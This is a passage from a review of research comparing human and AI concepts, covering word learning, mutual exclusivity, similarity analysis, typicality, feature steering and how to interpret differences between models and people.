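People and models both lowered their ratings most when an object lost parts, gained parts or changed shape, and much less when only its surface changed. Both therefore showed something like a shape bias, even for objects they had never seen before. The rank correlations between human and model ratings ranged from about 0.69 for Idefics-3 on backgrounds to about 0.93 for GPT-4o mini on missing parts.

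However, the models were much more likely to keep using the name. After ten steps of removing parts or bending the shape, people's average rating was below 3, meaning they disagreed, while most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6.

Some of the difference may come from a tendency to agree. Tür and colleagues gave Qwen2-VL 1,000 pairs of completely different objects and asked whether both could have the same name. The most common answer was 3, but 30% were 6. They assume that any person would answer 1 or 2, though they didn't test this. If the model accepts a shared name even for unrelated objects, its high ratings for altered objects don't show how widely it extends a concept. Making the model choose which of two objects has the name would avoid this problem, and the researchers would have to do the same with the other four models.

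By the last step, people rated unfamiliar objects about two points lower than familiar ones, while the models rated both about the same. Tür and colleagues suggest that people think of a familiar kind of thing as having a hidden nature that survives changes in appearance. The difference in people's ratings could also arise because they know how much chairs can vary but can't tell from a single example of an unfamiliar object which of its parts are essential.

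In a separate test, the models saw several captioned pictures, including the original with its invented name, and then named the altered version. They used the invented name most often for unfamiliar objects and least often for familiar ones, for which GPT-4o mini strongly preferred the usual name. Tür and colleagues compare this with mutual exclusivity. The comparison is loose because the prompt asked for the name that best described the picture, and "chair" is a sensible answer for a picture of a chair. People didn't take this test, so we don't know how many of them would have used the invented name.

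### Children and a network learn the same categories

In a February 2026 study, *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, Qiu and Leong tested structural comparison directly. They taught invented categories, each defined by size, shape or pattern, to 24 children aged 5 to 7 and to ResNet-18, a neural network for images. They trained the network 20 times from different random starting points.

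The children learned over Zoom. For each category they saw six pairs of objects, each for six seconds. The experimenter named objects in one, three or all six of the pairs, either both objects ("These are both modis") or only one ("Only this is a modi"). For the other pairs she just said, "Look at these!" The children then saw 12 new objects, half of them modis, and picked out the modis.

The researchers also varied how easy the pairs were to compare. In the easy version, if a modi was a striped object, two modis would have the same stripes but different colours, so their shared stripes stood out. A modi and a non-modi would differ only in pattern. In the hard version, two modis also had the same colour, which could be mistaken for the defining feature, and a modi and a non-modi differed in several ways.

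| Feature | Comparison | Children, 1 named pair | Children, 6 named pairs | Network, 1 named pair | Network, 6 named pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Easy | 100% | 96% | 53% | 80% |
| Shape | Hard | 79% | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Pattern | Easy | 100% | 100% | 68% | 90% |
| Pattern | Hard | 81% | 82% | 72% | 93% |
| Size | Easy | 69% | 100% | 91% | 90% |
| Size | Hard | 56% | 48% | 100% | 100% |

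Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The children did best on shape and worst on size, while the network did best on size and worst on shape. Across all the categories, the children scored about 20 percentage points lower when the pairs were hard to compare, but the drop was smallest for shape. The network's overall accuracy didn't depend reliably on how easy the pairs were to compare, but when shape defined the category, hard comparisons kept it from benefiting from extra names.

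More names generally helped the network but made no reliable difference to the children. The kind of naming may matter more for them. When the experimenter named three pairs, the children did better if more of those names were for two objects of the same kind. This fits the idea that a shared name encourages comparison, as it did with the apple and the pear. However, the analysis was exploratory, and the result for a single named pair tended in the opposite direction.

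The individual percentages for the children are uncertain because each comes from only about eight children. Twenty-four children learned six categories each, spread over 18 combinations of conditions. The average effects of shape and of easy comparison are based on much more data.

The scoring could also favour the children. As Qiu and Leong describe it, a child's score was the share of the six modis that the child picked out, while the network's score also counted objects that weren't modis. A child who picked too many objects would not lose points.

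The network had advantages of its own. When the experimenter only said "Look at these!", the children had to guess whether the two objects belonged together, but the network received this information for every pair. It also went through the training material 200 times. The children, however, had years of experience with objects and their names, and Qiu and Leong leave testing networks already trained on images to future work. The opposite results for shape and size are therefore good evidence about these two learners under these conditions, but they don't show that neural networks in general lack a shape bias. The vision-language models in the June study appear to have one.

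### How networks acquired mutual exclusivity

In 2019, Gandhi and Lake tested whether ordinary neural networks would match an unfamiliar word to an unfamiliar object. They paired 100 words with 100 objects, one to one, and trained networks on 90 of the pairs. They then entered one of the ten remaining words and added up the probability that the network gave to the ten remaining objects. A learner that had learned the one-to-one pattern would give them a total of 1, and an untrained network would give them about 0.1.

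Gandhi and Lake tested more than 400 networks with different designs and settings. Given a new word, no network assigned a total probability close to 1 to the objects that had no name yet, and in almost all of them that total fell towards 0 as training went on. The networks instead matched a new word such as "dax" to a cup, a hat or some other object that already had a name. Training on more word-object pairs didn't help.

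This happens because each training step raises the network's probability for the correct object for a word and lowers its probabilities for all the others. The ten remaining objects are never correct during training, so every step lowers their probabilities. The network learns that these objects are never the answer, which is true of the training data but wrong for a new word.

This would matter for any system that keeps encountering new things. In a simulation with photographs, where some categories were much more common than others, a network needed only about 9,000 images before it gave all the categories it hadn't seen yet a combined probability of less than 5%. But new categories kept appearing more than 5% of the time until about 112,000 images.

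A year later, Gulordava and colleagues found that the result depends on whether words compete for objects. In the 2019 networks, objects competed to be the meaning of a word, but words didn't compete for an object, so a cup that already had a name was no less suitable for "dax".

Gulordava and colleagues represented words and objects as vectors and trained the network to bring matching ones together. One version of the training also pushed each word away from the wrong objects, another pushed each object away from the wrong words, and a third did both. They then tried two ways of choosing an object for a new word. One chose the object whose vector was closest to the word's, and the other chose the object for which a speaker would be most likely to use the word.

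As an example of the second method, suppose that "dax" fits a book and an unfamiliar object equally well, scoring 1 for each, while "book" scores 9 for the book and 1 for the unfamiliar object. A speaker who meant the book would then say "dax" 1/10 of the time, and a speaker who meant the unfamiliar object would say it 1/2 of the time. "Dax" is therefore five times as likely to mean the unfamiliar object as the book, even though its scores for the two were tied.

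The researchers tested the methods on annotated transcripts of speech to children and on photographs with captions:

| What training pushed apart | Transcripts, closest vector | Transcripts, likely speaker | Photographs, closest vector | Photographs, likely speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words from wrong objects | 37% | 80% | 44% | 59% |
| Objects from wrong words | 67% | 78% | 54% | 54% |
| Both | 87% | 90% | 80% | 79% |
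| Guessing | 33% | 33% | 45% | 45% |

The percentages show how often the network chose the unfamiliar object. When it picked the object with the closest vector, it did no better than guessing unless words had competed for objects during training. Reasoning about the speaker could make up for the missing competition, fully in the transcripts but only partly in the photographs. Both psychological explanations of mutual exclusivity can therefore work in a neural network, so we can't tell from the behaviour alone which one is right for children.

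In *Visually Grounded Speech Models have a Mutual Exclusivity Bias*, Nortje, Oneață and colleagues (2024) point out that a network that learns written words starts with a random vector for each one, and the vector of a word it never encounters stays random. Gulordava and colleagues avoided this problem by including the new words and objects among the wrong answers during training, so the network had in a sense already encountered them.

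Nortje and colleagues used recorded speech instead. A network that processes sound can compute a meaningful vector for a word it has never heard, just as it can for a new photograph. They trained one on spoken words and pictures for 13 familiar categories, such as elephants and clocks, and tested it on 20 new ones, such as guitars. Given a new word, a familiar picture and a new picture, it chose the new picture 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The score depended on how much earlier training the network's parts had received. A different training formula raised the best result to 64%.

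Further tests ruled out two simpler explanations. When both pictures were new, the network chose at about chance, so it hadn't already learned the new words. It wasn't simply choosing whichever picture was new either, because it chose the familiar picture 70% to 87% of the time when the word was familiar. The effect seems to come from how training arranged the vectors. Training pushed the familiar categories apart, and new words and new pictures usually ended up closer to each other than to the familiar ones. The exceptions were often words that sounded alike. Given the spoken word "bus" and pictures of a bus and a boat, the network chose the boat 91% of the time.

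Larger vision-language models don't reliably show mutual exclusivity either. Thai, Stojanov and colleagues (2025), in *MEBench*, placed everyday objects and specially designed unfamiliar ones in computer-generated rooms and asked seven models, including Gemini 2.0, questions such as "Where is the dax?" They counted only the cases where a model had recognised the familiar objects, and calculated a score from how often it applied the new word to each kind of object:

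score = (share unfamiliar − share familiar) / (share unfamiliar + share familiar)

A model that applies the word to the unfamiliar object 60% of the time and to a familiar one 20% of the time scores (0.6 − 0.2) / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5. The remaining 20%, where it points at the background or doesn't answer, doesn't affect the score.

Thai and colleagues found only a weak tendency towards mutual exclusivity, and every model's scores fell sharply when the scenes became slightly more complex, for instance with two familiar objects instead of one. Part of such a fall comes from the change in chance level. Adding a second familiar object to a scene with one unfamiliar object lowers the score of a model that chooses at random from 0 to −0.33, because it then picks a familiar object two-thirds of the time instead of half. Measuring how much of the tendency disappeared therefore requires a separate chance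 level for each kind of scene. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and most were specialised systems for finding objects in pictures.

### Training a model to learn words

Learning 90 words did not teach Gandhi and Lake's networks how to learn new ones. Meta-learning trains a model on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning. *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to words in text.

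The model read five sentences in a row in which a placeholder replaced the same fairly rare word, such as "ski", and learned to predict each sentence from those before it. After "Susie learned to [blank] last winter", a sentence about people doing the same thing on snowy mountains is easier to predict, but only if the model has worked out roughly what the missing word means. The next five sentences used the same placeholder for a different word, so the model couldn't store one meaning for it and had to work out a new one each time.

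Wang and colleagues trained small models in this way, with ordinary text prediction mixed in. They used two collections of text. One was 5.8 million tokens of speech to children, and the other was 7.8 million tokens that also included books, adult conversation and Wikipedia articles. Each is roughly as much language as a child hears in a year.

The test used words that had not appeared in training. Each model received four sentences for each of four hidden words, plus one extra sentence, and had to identify which of the four words was missing from the extra sentence. The researchers measured how probable the extra sentence was after each set of four, and took the word whose set made it most probable as the model's answer. The models got 72% right on speech to children and 77% on the mixed text, compared with 25% for guessing. Llama 3 8B, which had trained on vastly more text, scored 71% and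 78%.

The small models had an advantage because they were trained on exactly this format and the researchers had tuned their settings on the same kind of question. Llama had no such training and was given an invented word such as "dax" instead of the placeholder, which Wang and colleagues admit may have misled it. After the same kind of training, Llama got better at telling new words apart, identifying their grammatical type, and writing definitions and new sentences for them.

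The results show that a model trained on about as much language as a child hears in a year can learn to pick up new words. They are less informative about how children do it. Children may also get better at learning words with practice, which might explain why their vocabulary growth accelerates. But children don't hear five uses of "ski" in a row, as the model does. A child may hear the word once and then again weeks later, and has to remember the first use to benefit from it.

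## Comparing how concepts are organised inside models

Two learners can give the same answer for different reasons. When asked whether a dog or a rope is more like a cat, one may choose the dog because dogs and cats are both animals, and the other because people often mention dogs and cats together. They might well disagree if asked whether a cat or a leash is more like a dog.

A test that scores one answer at a time can easily miss such differences, so researchers also compare how people and models relate many words to one another. For a model, they can use either its answers or the vectors it computes. They can measure how similar each pair of words is for people and for each model, then compare those similarities. They can't match the vectors number by number, because the tenth number in one model's vector doesn't correspond to the tenth in another's, and people's judgements aren't vectors.

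### Representational similarity analysis on four words

Representational similarity analysis starts with a table of similarities for each system. Suppose a person rates the similarity of four words from 0 to 100:

| Person | dog | cat | leash |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 90 | | |
| leash | 30 | 20 | |
| rope | 10 | 5 | 80 |

For a model, researchers usually calculate the cosine similarity of two vectors a and b:

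cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |a| is the length of the vector. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. Suppose the model's vectors give these similarities:

| Model | dog | cat | leash |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.65 | | |
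| leash | 0.70 | 0.35 | |
| rope | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

The next step is to calculate the rank correlation across the six pairs, so the different scales don't matter.

| Pair | Person's rank | Model's rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| leash–rope | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| dog–leash | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| cat–leash | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| dog–rope | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| cat–rope | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 6 / (6 × 35), or about 0.83. That is fairly high, even though the person puts "dog" closest to "cat" and the model puts it closest to "leash". A researcher should therefore also look at the pairs on which the person and the model differ most.

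The pairs also aren't independent evidence, because a different vector for "dog" would change three of the six similarities. A study of forty words is therefore small, even though it yields 780 pairs.

### How much of the match comes from concreteness

*The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (Iaia, Choksi and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 40 German nouns. Forty German speakers saw the words in sets of three and picked the word least like the other two. Together they judged each of the 9,880 possible sets once. The researchers counted the two remaining words as similar. For example, 38 sets contained both "body" and "face", and the similarity of these two words was the share of those sets in which people picked the third word.

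The human similarities had a rank correlation of 0.53 with those from word2vec and 0.51 with those from fastText, two older methods that give every word a single fixed vector. The correlations were 0.24 and 0.37 for two versions of BERT and 0.14 for GPT-2. These low values are a poor guide to how the full BERT and GPT-2 models organise the words, because the researchers used the networks' initial word vectors, which do not yet reflect context.

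People's choices partly followed how concrete the words were, although the task didn't mention concreteness. To measure how much this contributed to the match, Iaia and colleagues fitted a formula to predict a word's vector from its concreteness, then subtracted the prediction from the real vector. The correlations with people's choices fell by 20.6% on average. Word2vec's correlation fell the most, by 26%, from 0.53 to about 0.39.

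The paper's full title overstates the role of concreteness by saying that it implicitly drives the match, since about four-fifths of the average correlation remained. (Shared variation, the square of the correlation, fell by more, about 37%.) The choice of words also favoured concreteness, because the researchers deliberately picked nouns that varied widely in it but kept every word between five and nine letters long, which gave word length little chance to matter.

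Still, as with the ratings of early-learned words, a model can achieve part of the match just by separating concrete words from abstract ones if the list contains both.

### One set of concepts, three tasks

If people have a single organised store of concepts, different tasks should reveal the same organisation. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested this with the names of 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. They compared three kinds of human data:

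- **Features.** Belgian students listed features of each thing in Dutch, and four raters judged which features were true of which things.
- **Choices.** Eighteen American online workers decided which of two things was more similar to a third.
- **Ratings.** Ten American online workers rated the similarity of all 435 pairs from 1 to 7.

The researchers turned each set of answers into a map on which similar things lie close together. To compare two maps, they rotated and rescaled one to fit the other, then calculated the squared Procrustes correlation, which is the share of the variation in one map that the other accounts for. The human maps matched well despite differences in task, language and country: 96% for features and choices, 84% for features and ratings, and 72% for choices and ratings.

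GPT-3 did the same three tasks. The table shows how well its maps matched people's:

| GPT-3's task | Human features | Human choices | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Choices | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Ratings | 32% | 14% | 51% |

GPT-3's ratings also accounted for less than half of the variation in its own feature and choice maps. Suresh and colleagues conclude that people have a stable conceptual core, which a language model may lack because it computes each word's vector from the surrounding text.

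The results support a weaker conclusion. GPT-3's feature and choice maps matched each other at 72%, the same as people's choice and rating maps. Most of the inconsistency came from the ratings, and a model can rate badly because it mishandles the scale. The human ratings were also averaged over ten people, which removes much of the noise, whereas GPT-3 seems to have rated each pair only once.

The choice of words makes even the high percentages hard to interpret. More than half of the pairs, 225 of 435, combine a tool with a reptile or amphibian. A map that only separated the tools from the animals would match the human maps quite well.

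### One task, many contexts

Two years later, a team at Fudan University reported a stable structure inside a newer model. In *Human-like conceptual representations emerge from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025; not the Xu and colleagues who compared sensory ratings) gave the model a reverse-dictionary task. The model saw some definitions with their words, then had to produce the word for a new definition, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". The researchers treated the vector that the model computed just before producing the word as its representation of the concept.

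The researchers mainly tested the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, without any chat training, on 1,854 everyday objects. It produced exactly the right word 79.5% of the time with one example and 89.5% with 24. The similarities between its vectors also stabilised with more examples. Their correlation with the similarities after 120 examples was 0.80 after one example and 0.97 after 24. Among 67 models, those that were better at finding the word also organised the concepts more like Llama 3 did.

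The structure predicted human judgements well:

| Human data | Llama 3 vectors | Fixed word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity ratings of word pairs (rank correlation) | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Odd one out of three pictures | 63% | 48% |
| Category of an object | 92% | 78% |

Guessing would get 33% of the picture choices right, and the researchers estimate, based on how consistent people's choices were, that no method could get more than about 68%. The vectors also predicted ratings of features such as animals' speed, with a median correlation of 0.82 across 52 combinations of category and feature.

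Finally, the researchers used brain scans of three people looking at pictures of the objects. For each small region of the brain, they fitted a formula that predicts its activity from the model's vector for the object. These predictions worked across much of the visual cortex and were better than predictions from fixed word vectors. The model's vectors captured less about colour, texture and shape than vectors based on people's similarity judgements. This fits the weak agreement on sensory ratings in other studies.

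### Why the two results differ

Suresh and colleagues switched between listing, choosing and rating tasks, while the Fudan team kept the same task and changed only the examples in the prompt. A correlation of 0.97 between two sets of examples is good evidence that the structure doesn't depend on the examples, but it doesn't show whether the structure would stay the same if the task changed.

The two studies also measured different things, since the 2023 maps came from GPT-3's answers and the 2025 similarities came from Llama 3's vectors. A model with stable vectors could still give inconsistent answers if it used them in one task but not in another. Definitions probably made the vectors more stable too, because "bat" can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, while a definition fits only one.

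The models differ in age and training, and 1,854 varied objects are a broader sample than 30 tools and reptiles. Either could help explain why the results differ. To separate these explanations, a researcher could give Llama 3 the three tasks from 2023 and compare the resulting maps with one another and with the model's reverse-dictionary vectors. If the vectors stayed the same but the answers differed between tasks, both teams would be right about what they measured.

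### Broad categories and typical members

People consider some members of a category more typical than others. A robin, for example, seems a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested whether models' vectors reflect both the categories and these differences in typicality. The human data come from three classic studies, published between 1973 and 1978 by Eleanor Rosch and by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg, and cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. The researchers tested only open models, more than 40 of them, because providers of commercial models don't give access to the vectors.

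To find a model's categories, the researchers used k-means, a method that splits vectors into a chosen number of groups so that each vector lies as close as possible to the centre of its group. They compared these groups with the human categories on a scale where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means identical groups. Scores averaged about 0.55 at the stage of processing where each model did best. BERT-large scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. The scores for the models' input vectors are less certain, because the text gives their average as about 0.45 but the appendix lists none as high as 0.30.

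The models captured typicality less well. The researchers measured how close the vector for an item, such as "robin", was to the vector for its category, "bird", and compared these similarities with people's typicality ratings. Most rank correlations were below 0.2. The largest Llama 3.1 model scored 0.12 to 0.16 on the three datasets, while the much older word2vec scored 0.35 to 0.44.

These low correlations may partly come from the calculation. The results that the paper marks as significant are those one would expect if the researchers pooled all the items in a dataset. Pooling can hide agreement within categories, as in this invented example:

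| Item | Human typicality (0 to 10) | Model's similarity to the category name |
|---|---|---|
| Chair (furniture) | 10 | 0.3 |
| Robin (bird) | 9 | 0.6 |
| Lamp (furniture) | 4 | 0.2 |
| Penguin (bird) | 3 | 0.5 |

The model ranks the robin above the penguin and the chair above the lamp, as people do. But the rank correlation across all four items is 0, because the model places both birds closer to "bird" than either piece of furniture is to "furniture". Calculating the correlation within each category and then averaging would avoid this problem.

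### Compression and preserved meaning

Shani and colleagues also asked how well people and models balance two aims. Broad categories are economical, because there are few of them to keep track of, but they lump together things that differ. The researchers combined the two costs in one score:

L = I + β × D

I = log₂ N − (1/N) × Σ n log₂ n

N is the number of items and n is the number in each category. I is the number of bits of information an item's category gives about which item it is, so it rises as the categories get finer. D is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its category, and it falls as the categories get finer. β sets how much D counts. A lower L is supposed to mean a better balance between I and D.

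Suppose the vectors of four items are single numbers: 0, 2, 6 and 8.

| Grouping | I | D | L if β = 0.5 | L if β = 1 | L if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 0 with 2, and 6 with 8 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Each item by itself | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Two pairs are best when β is 0.5, leaving the items ungrouped is best when β is 2, and the two options tie when β is 1. Doubling all the vectors would multiply D by four, which has the same effect as multiplying β by four. The best grouping therefore depends on the scale of the vectors and on β, which has no obvious right value.

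Shani and colleagues set β to 1 and found that the groups formed from models' vectors always had a lower L than the human categories. They conclude that models compress aggressively, while people accept less efficient concepts that preserve more meaning.

But the method favoured the models. K-means forms its groups by making D small. The human categories came without vectors, so their D also has to be calculated from a model's vectors. Groups fitted to a set of vectors will nearly always have a lower D on those vectors than groups from anywhere else, whatever people's concepts are like. Changing β would alter the size of this advantage but not remove its cause. A researcher could check this by fitting groups to a map of people's similarity judgements and then measuring the model's groups on that map. People would probably then appear more efficient than the model.

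The claim about compression depends heavily on the formula and on how the researchers formed the groups. The results on categories and typicality don't use the formula.

It is also unclear whether such compression matters for what a model can do. Across 13 models, L correlated at only −0.20 with scores on MMLU, a standard knowledge test, but with so few models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.4. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) measured compression differently, by how much information a model's vectors carry about its input and about the output it predicts. By that measure, how close a model came to the best possible compression predicted its benchmark scores.

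### What people mention and models leave out

The word "art" may make a person think of a painting, a feeling of awe, a favourite concert or creativity. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, what came to mind for 293 abstract nouns. Another model sorted the answers into four kinds: sensory and motor properties, emotions and inner states, social properties, and verbal associations. (When the researchers sorted some of the answers by hand, the results barely changed.)

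The three models named above gave more verbal associations than people and mentioned emotions and inner states less often, and the other models followed the same pattern. The researchers then tested whether models and people mentioned each kind of property for the same words. The best model's answers correlated with people's at about 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. The human study used German words and the models got English translations, which may have lowered the models' figure somewhat. But a second experiment, with different words and categories, gave similar figures of 0.33 and 0.91. The models resembled one another more than they resembled people, and larger models weren't reliably closer to people.

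The same models did much better when they rated 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, such as colour, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with about 0.89 between people, and larger models did better than smaller ones. The two tasks use different words and measures, so 0.37 and 0.76 can't be compared exactly. The gap suggests that how closely a model resembles people still depends a great deal on the task, and that GPT-3's age can't fully explain the 2023 result. But here the models did well on ratings, the task on which GPT-3 had done worst.

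Chlapanis and colleagues also looked inside two Gemma 3 models with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites a model's vector as a combination of a few features, each of which tends to be active for recognisable content. For most of the dimensions, they found a feature whose activity correlated at 0.6 to 0.8 with people's ratings of the nouns, even though they had prompted the models only for properties. The models therefore held information about emotion or social life that hardly appeared in their answers.

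### Decodable and used structure

Information is decodable if researchers can predict it from a model's vectors, but the model uses that information only if its answers depend on it. A researcher might predict the number of letters in a word from its vector, but that doesn't mean the model relies on word length to compare a dog with a cat. The formulas that predicted brain activity from Llama 3's vectors likewise show what information the vectors contain, not whether the model uses it. Xu and colleagues at Fudan concede that models don't necessarily use these representations when generating ordinary text.

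To show that a model uses a structure, a researcher has to change that structure and observe the model's behaviour. Iaia and colleagues removed concreteness from the vectors and recalculated the similarities, but they didn't run a model with the altered vectors, so we don't know whether its answers would have changed.

Chlapanis and colleagues held a single feature at a high value in the smaller Gemma model while it listed properties. Social properties increased by 14.7% with the social feature, and properties about inner states increased by 9.4% with the feature for inner states. The increases for the sensory and motor features were about 5%.

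The researchers rightly call this a sanity check, because forcing a feature to a high value shows that it can affect the answers, not that it normally does. Some of the features were also active for words outside their dimension, so the researchers may have changed more than they intended.

A stronger test would lower the feature as well as raise it, keep it within its normal range, and compare the effect with that of equally large changes to randomly chosen features. The researcher should also predict beforehand which answers will change and which will not.

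In the invented example, the model put "dog" closest to "leash". A researcher could shift the model's vector for "dog" towards "cat" while the model is running, then ask whether a cat or a leash is more like a dog. If the answer changed from "leash" to "cat", that would be good evidence that the model uses the similarity between the vectors to answer the question, provided that the model still answered "leash" when asked what people use to walk a dog and that random shifts of the same size had no such effect. If the answer stayed the same, the model might not use that similarity, or it might hold the same information elsewhere, so the researcher would have to repeat the test at other stages of processing.

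## Judging what a difference says about concept alignment

A model that takes an ironic remark literally when most people don't may still have the concept of irony, because its answer depends on more than that concept. We can conclude that the model lacks the concept only if no other difference between the model and the people could have produced the different answers.

Psychologists distinguish competence from performance for this reason. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how closely behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats in an exam may perform well without competence, and a student who panics may perform badly despite having it. Researchers who study people allow for both possibilities. Millière and Rathkopf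 argue that researchers who study language models mostly allow only for good performance without competence, so they are suspicious of good scores but accept bad ones as evidence that a model lacks competence.

### Other explanations for a different answer

The model may have faced a harder test for reasons unrelated to the concept. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people did better than models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with nested clauses. The people received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got only the sentences. When another researcher added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

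A task can still be harder for models than for people when both do it under the same conditions. In one kind of letter puzzle, ABC turns into ABE, and the participant has to say what MNO turns into. Models did worse when researchers scrambled the alphabet, and one team concluded that the models had no general grasp of analogy. Another team replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which models do badly without a tool. People have to count too, but they can look back at the alphabet, so counting may hardly slow them down. Giving the models a counting tool would test this explanation.

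The human data may also be at fault. If a second group of similar people would differ from the first as much as the model does, we can conclude little about the model from its difference.

Missing sensory input is a harder case. A model that reads a description of a picture may lack a detail that people could see, and a researcher can fix this by adding the detail. But if a model's concept of a peach differs from people's because it has never touched one, the missing input has caused a real difference in concepts. For some words, researchers could compare the model with people who lack the same sense, such as by asking people blind from birth to rate colour words. If their answers resembled those of sighted people, lack of sight alone wouldn't explain why the model's answers differed.

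A model may also have a skill that it doesn't use. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of small networks trained on clock arithmetic, in which 10 + 5 = 3. The networks had formed a general method for adding, but answers they had memorised earlier interfered with it and caused mistakes on new sums. A model's probabilities can reveal a skill that its replies don't, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of judging whether someone holds a false belief. Hints and extra reasoning can also reveal unused skills, but a hint may give away the answer, so the researcher needs an irrelevant hint as a control.

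Finally, the researcher may have compared the model with the wrong people, or with none at all. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for judging a nonhuman against an inflated picture of human ability. A researcher does this by dismissing people's mistakes as carelessness while treating every mistake by a model as ignorance. Comparing the model with people's actual scores under matched conditions is fairer.

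| Other explanation | Check | Result that favours a difference in concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Test format | Ask about the same concept in another format, with the same instructions and practice for both | The difference remains |
| Noisy human data | Collect answers from a second, similar group of people | The two groups match each other much better than they match the model |
| Missing sensory input | Add the missing information to the question, or test people who lack the same sense | The model still differs from people with the same information |
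| Unused skill | Measure probabilities, allow more reasoning or give a hint, with an irrelevant hint as a control | None of these helps more than the control |
| Wrong comparison group | Test people of other ages, backgrounds or levels of knowledge | The model differs from every group more than the groups differ from one another |

### Two differences put to the test

Weaker models made errors by taking irony in television dialogue literally. In Chinese, the gap between these models and people was too large for noise to explain. Testing a broader group than the ten Cambridge students might narrow the gap but would probably not close it. Tone of voice often signals irony, so the comparison is fair only if people read the dialogue too.

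Much of GPT-4o's trouble with irony comes from not using a skill it has. But asking models about the speaker's thoughts hardly made their errors on television dialogue less literal, so we don't yet know whether the weaker models have the skill at all. Nobody has reported how well they explain the remarks in their own words.

In the second case, GPT-4o exaggerates the link between a word's association with babies and the age at which children learn it. Noise probably explains only part of this. The long list of early words may also have led GPT-4o to use knowledge of children's vocabulary, and asking about one word per prompt would test whether the list mattered. Missing senses and an unused skill are unlikely explanations, since neither is likely to make the link stronger.

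The comparison group needs checking too. The human ratings came from adults, some of whom may rarely spend time with babies. If nursery workers' ratings predicted children's learning as well as GPT-4o's do, GPT-4o would resemble people who know a lot about babies.

A researcher could also choose words that separate two ideas GPT-4o may have confused: how closely a word is related to babies and how early children learn it. "Midwife" is closely related to babies, but babies don't say it, while "car" is learned early but has no special connection to babies. If GPT-4o rated "midwife" lower than people do and "car" higher, it would seem to be rating how early children learn a word. The researcher still wouldn't know whether GPT-4o had a different concept or had misread the question, so the next step would be to explain the question more clearly and see whether the ratings changed.

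### When agreement hides different concepts

A good score can be just as misleading as a bad one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams work for people, despite covering only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a concept, because people misunderstand concepts in few and predictable ways. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher can find the mistake with one or two questions.

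To make this precise, they treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f. For every possible example or definition x, f(x) is 1 if the interpretation accepts x and 0 if it doesn't. The correct interpretation is f*. A set of questions S is a keystone if no human misunderstanding can survive it:

if f is a human interpretation and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers every question in S correctly but f ≠ f*. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that exams written for people are valid tests of models if models and people have the same set of possible interpretations. The exams are also valid under the slightly weaker condition that models have no misunderstandings that people lack.

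To look for such misunderstandings, the researchers asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When they then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time both at producing examples and at editing them. They were wrong about 27.5% of the time when judging whether something was an example, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing.

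Mancoridis and colleagues argue, with examples, that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, but they didn't measure how often people make them. Plenty of people could define a Shakespearean sonnet and still write one with faulty metre. Some of the questions also required judgement, such as whether a post on an internet forum shows a particular psychological bias.

Some of the failures may come from not applying a concept rather than from having a different one. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't. The researchers see this as a combination of answers no human would give. It could also mean that GPT-4o knew what a rhyme was but didn't use that knowledge while writing. Across a slightly larger set of models, about 11% of the models' judgements of their own examples contradicted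 what they had set out to write. The figure was 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers.

If a model gives the same answer as people on 60 questions drawn at random from a large set, one can be 95% confident that it would differ on fewer than about 5% of that set, since 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05. This bound does not apply to other kinds of question. Vision-language models, for example, agreed with people about invented names for slightly altered objects, but kept accepting the names for objects altered well beyond the point where people stopped. A test of shared concepts should therefore include unfamiliar cases, and the researcher should choose them before seeing where the model does well.

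### From concepts to values

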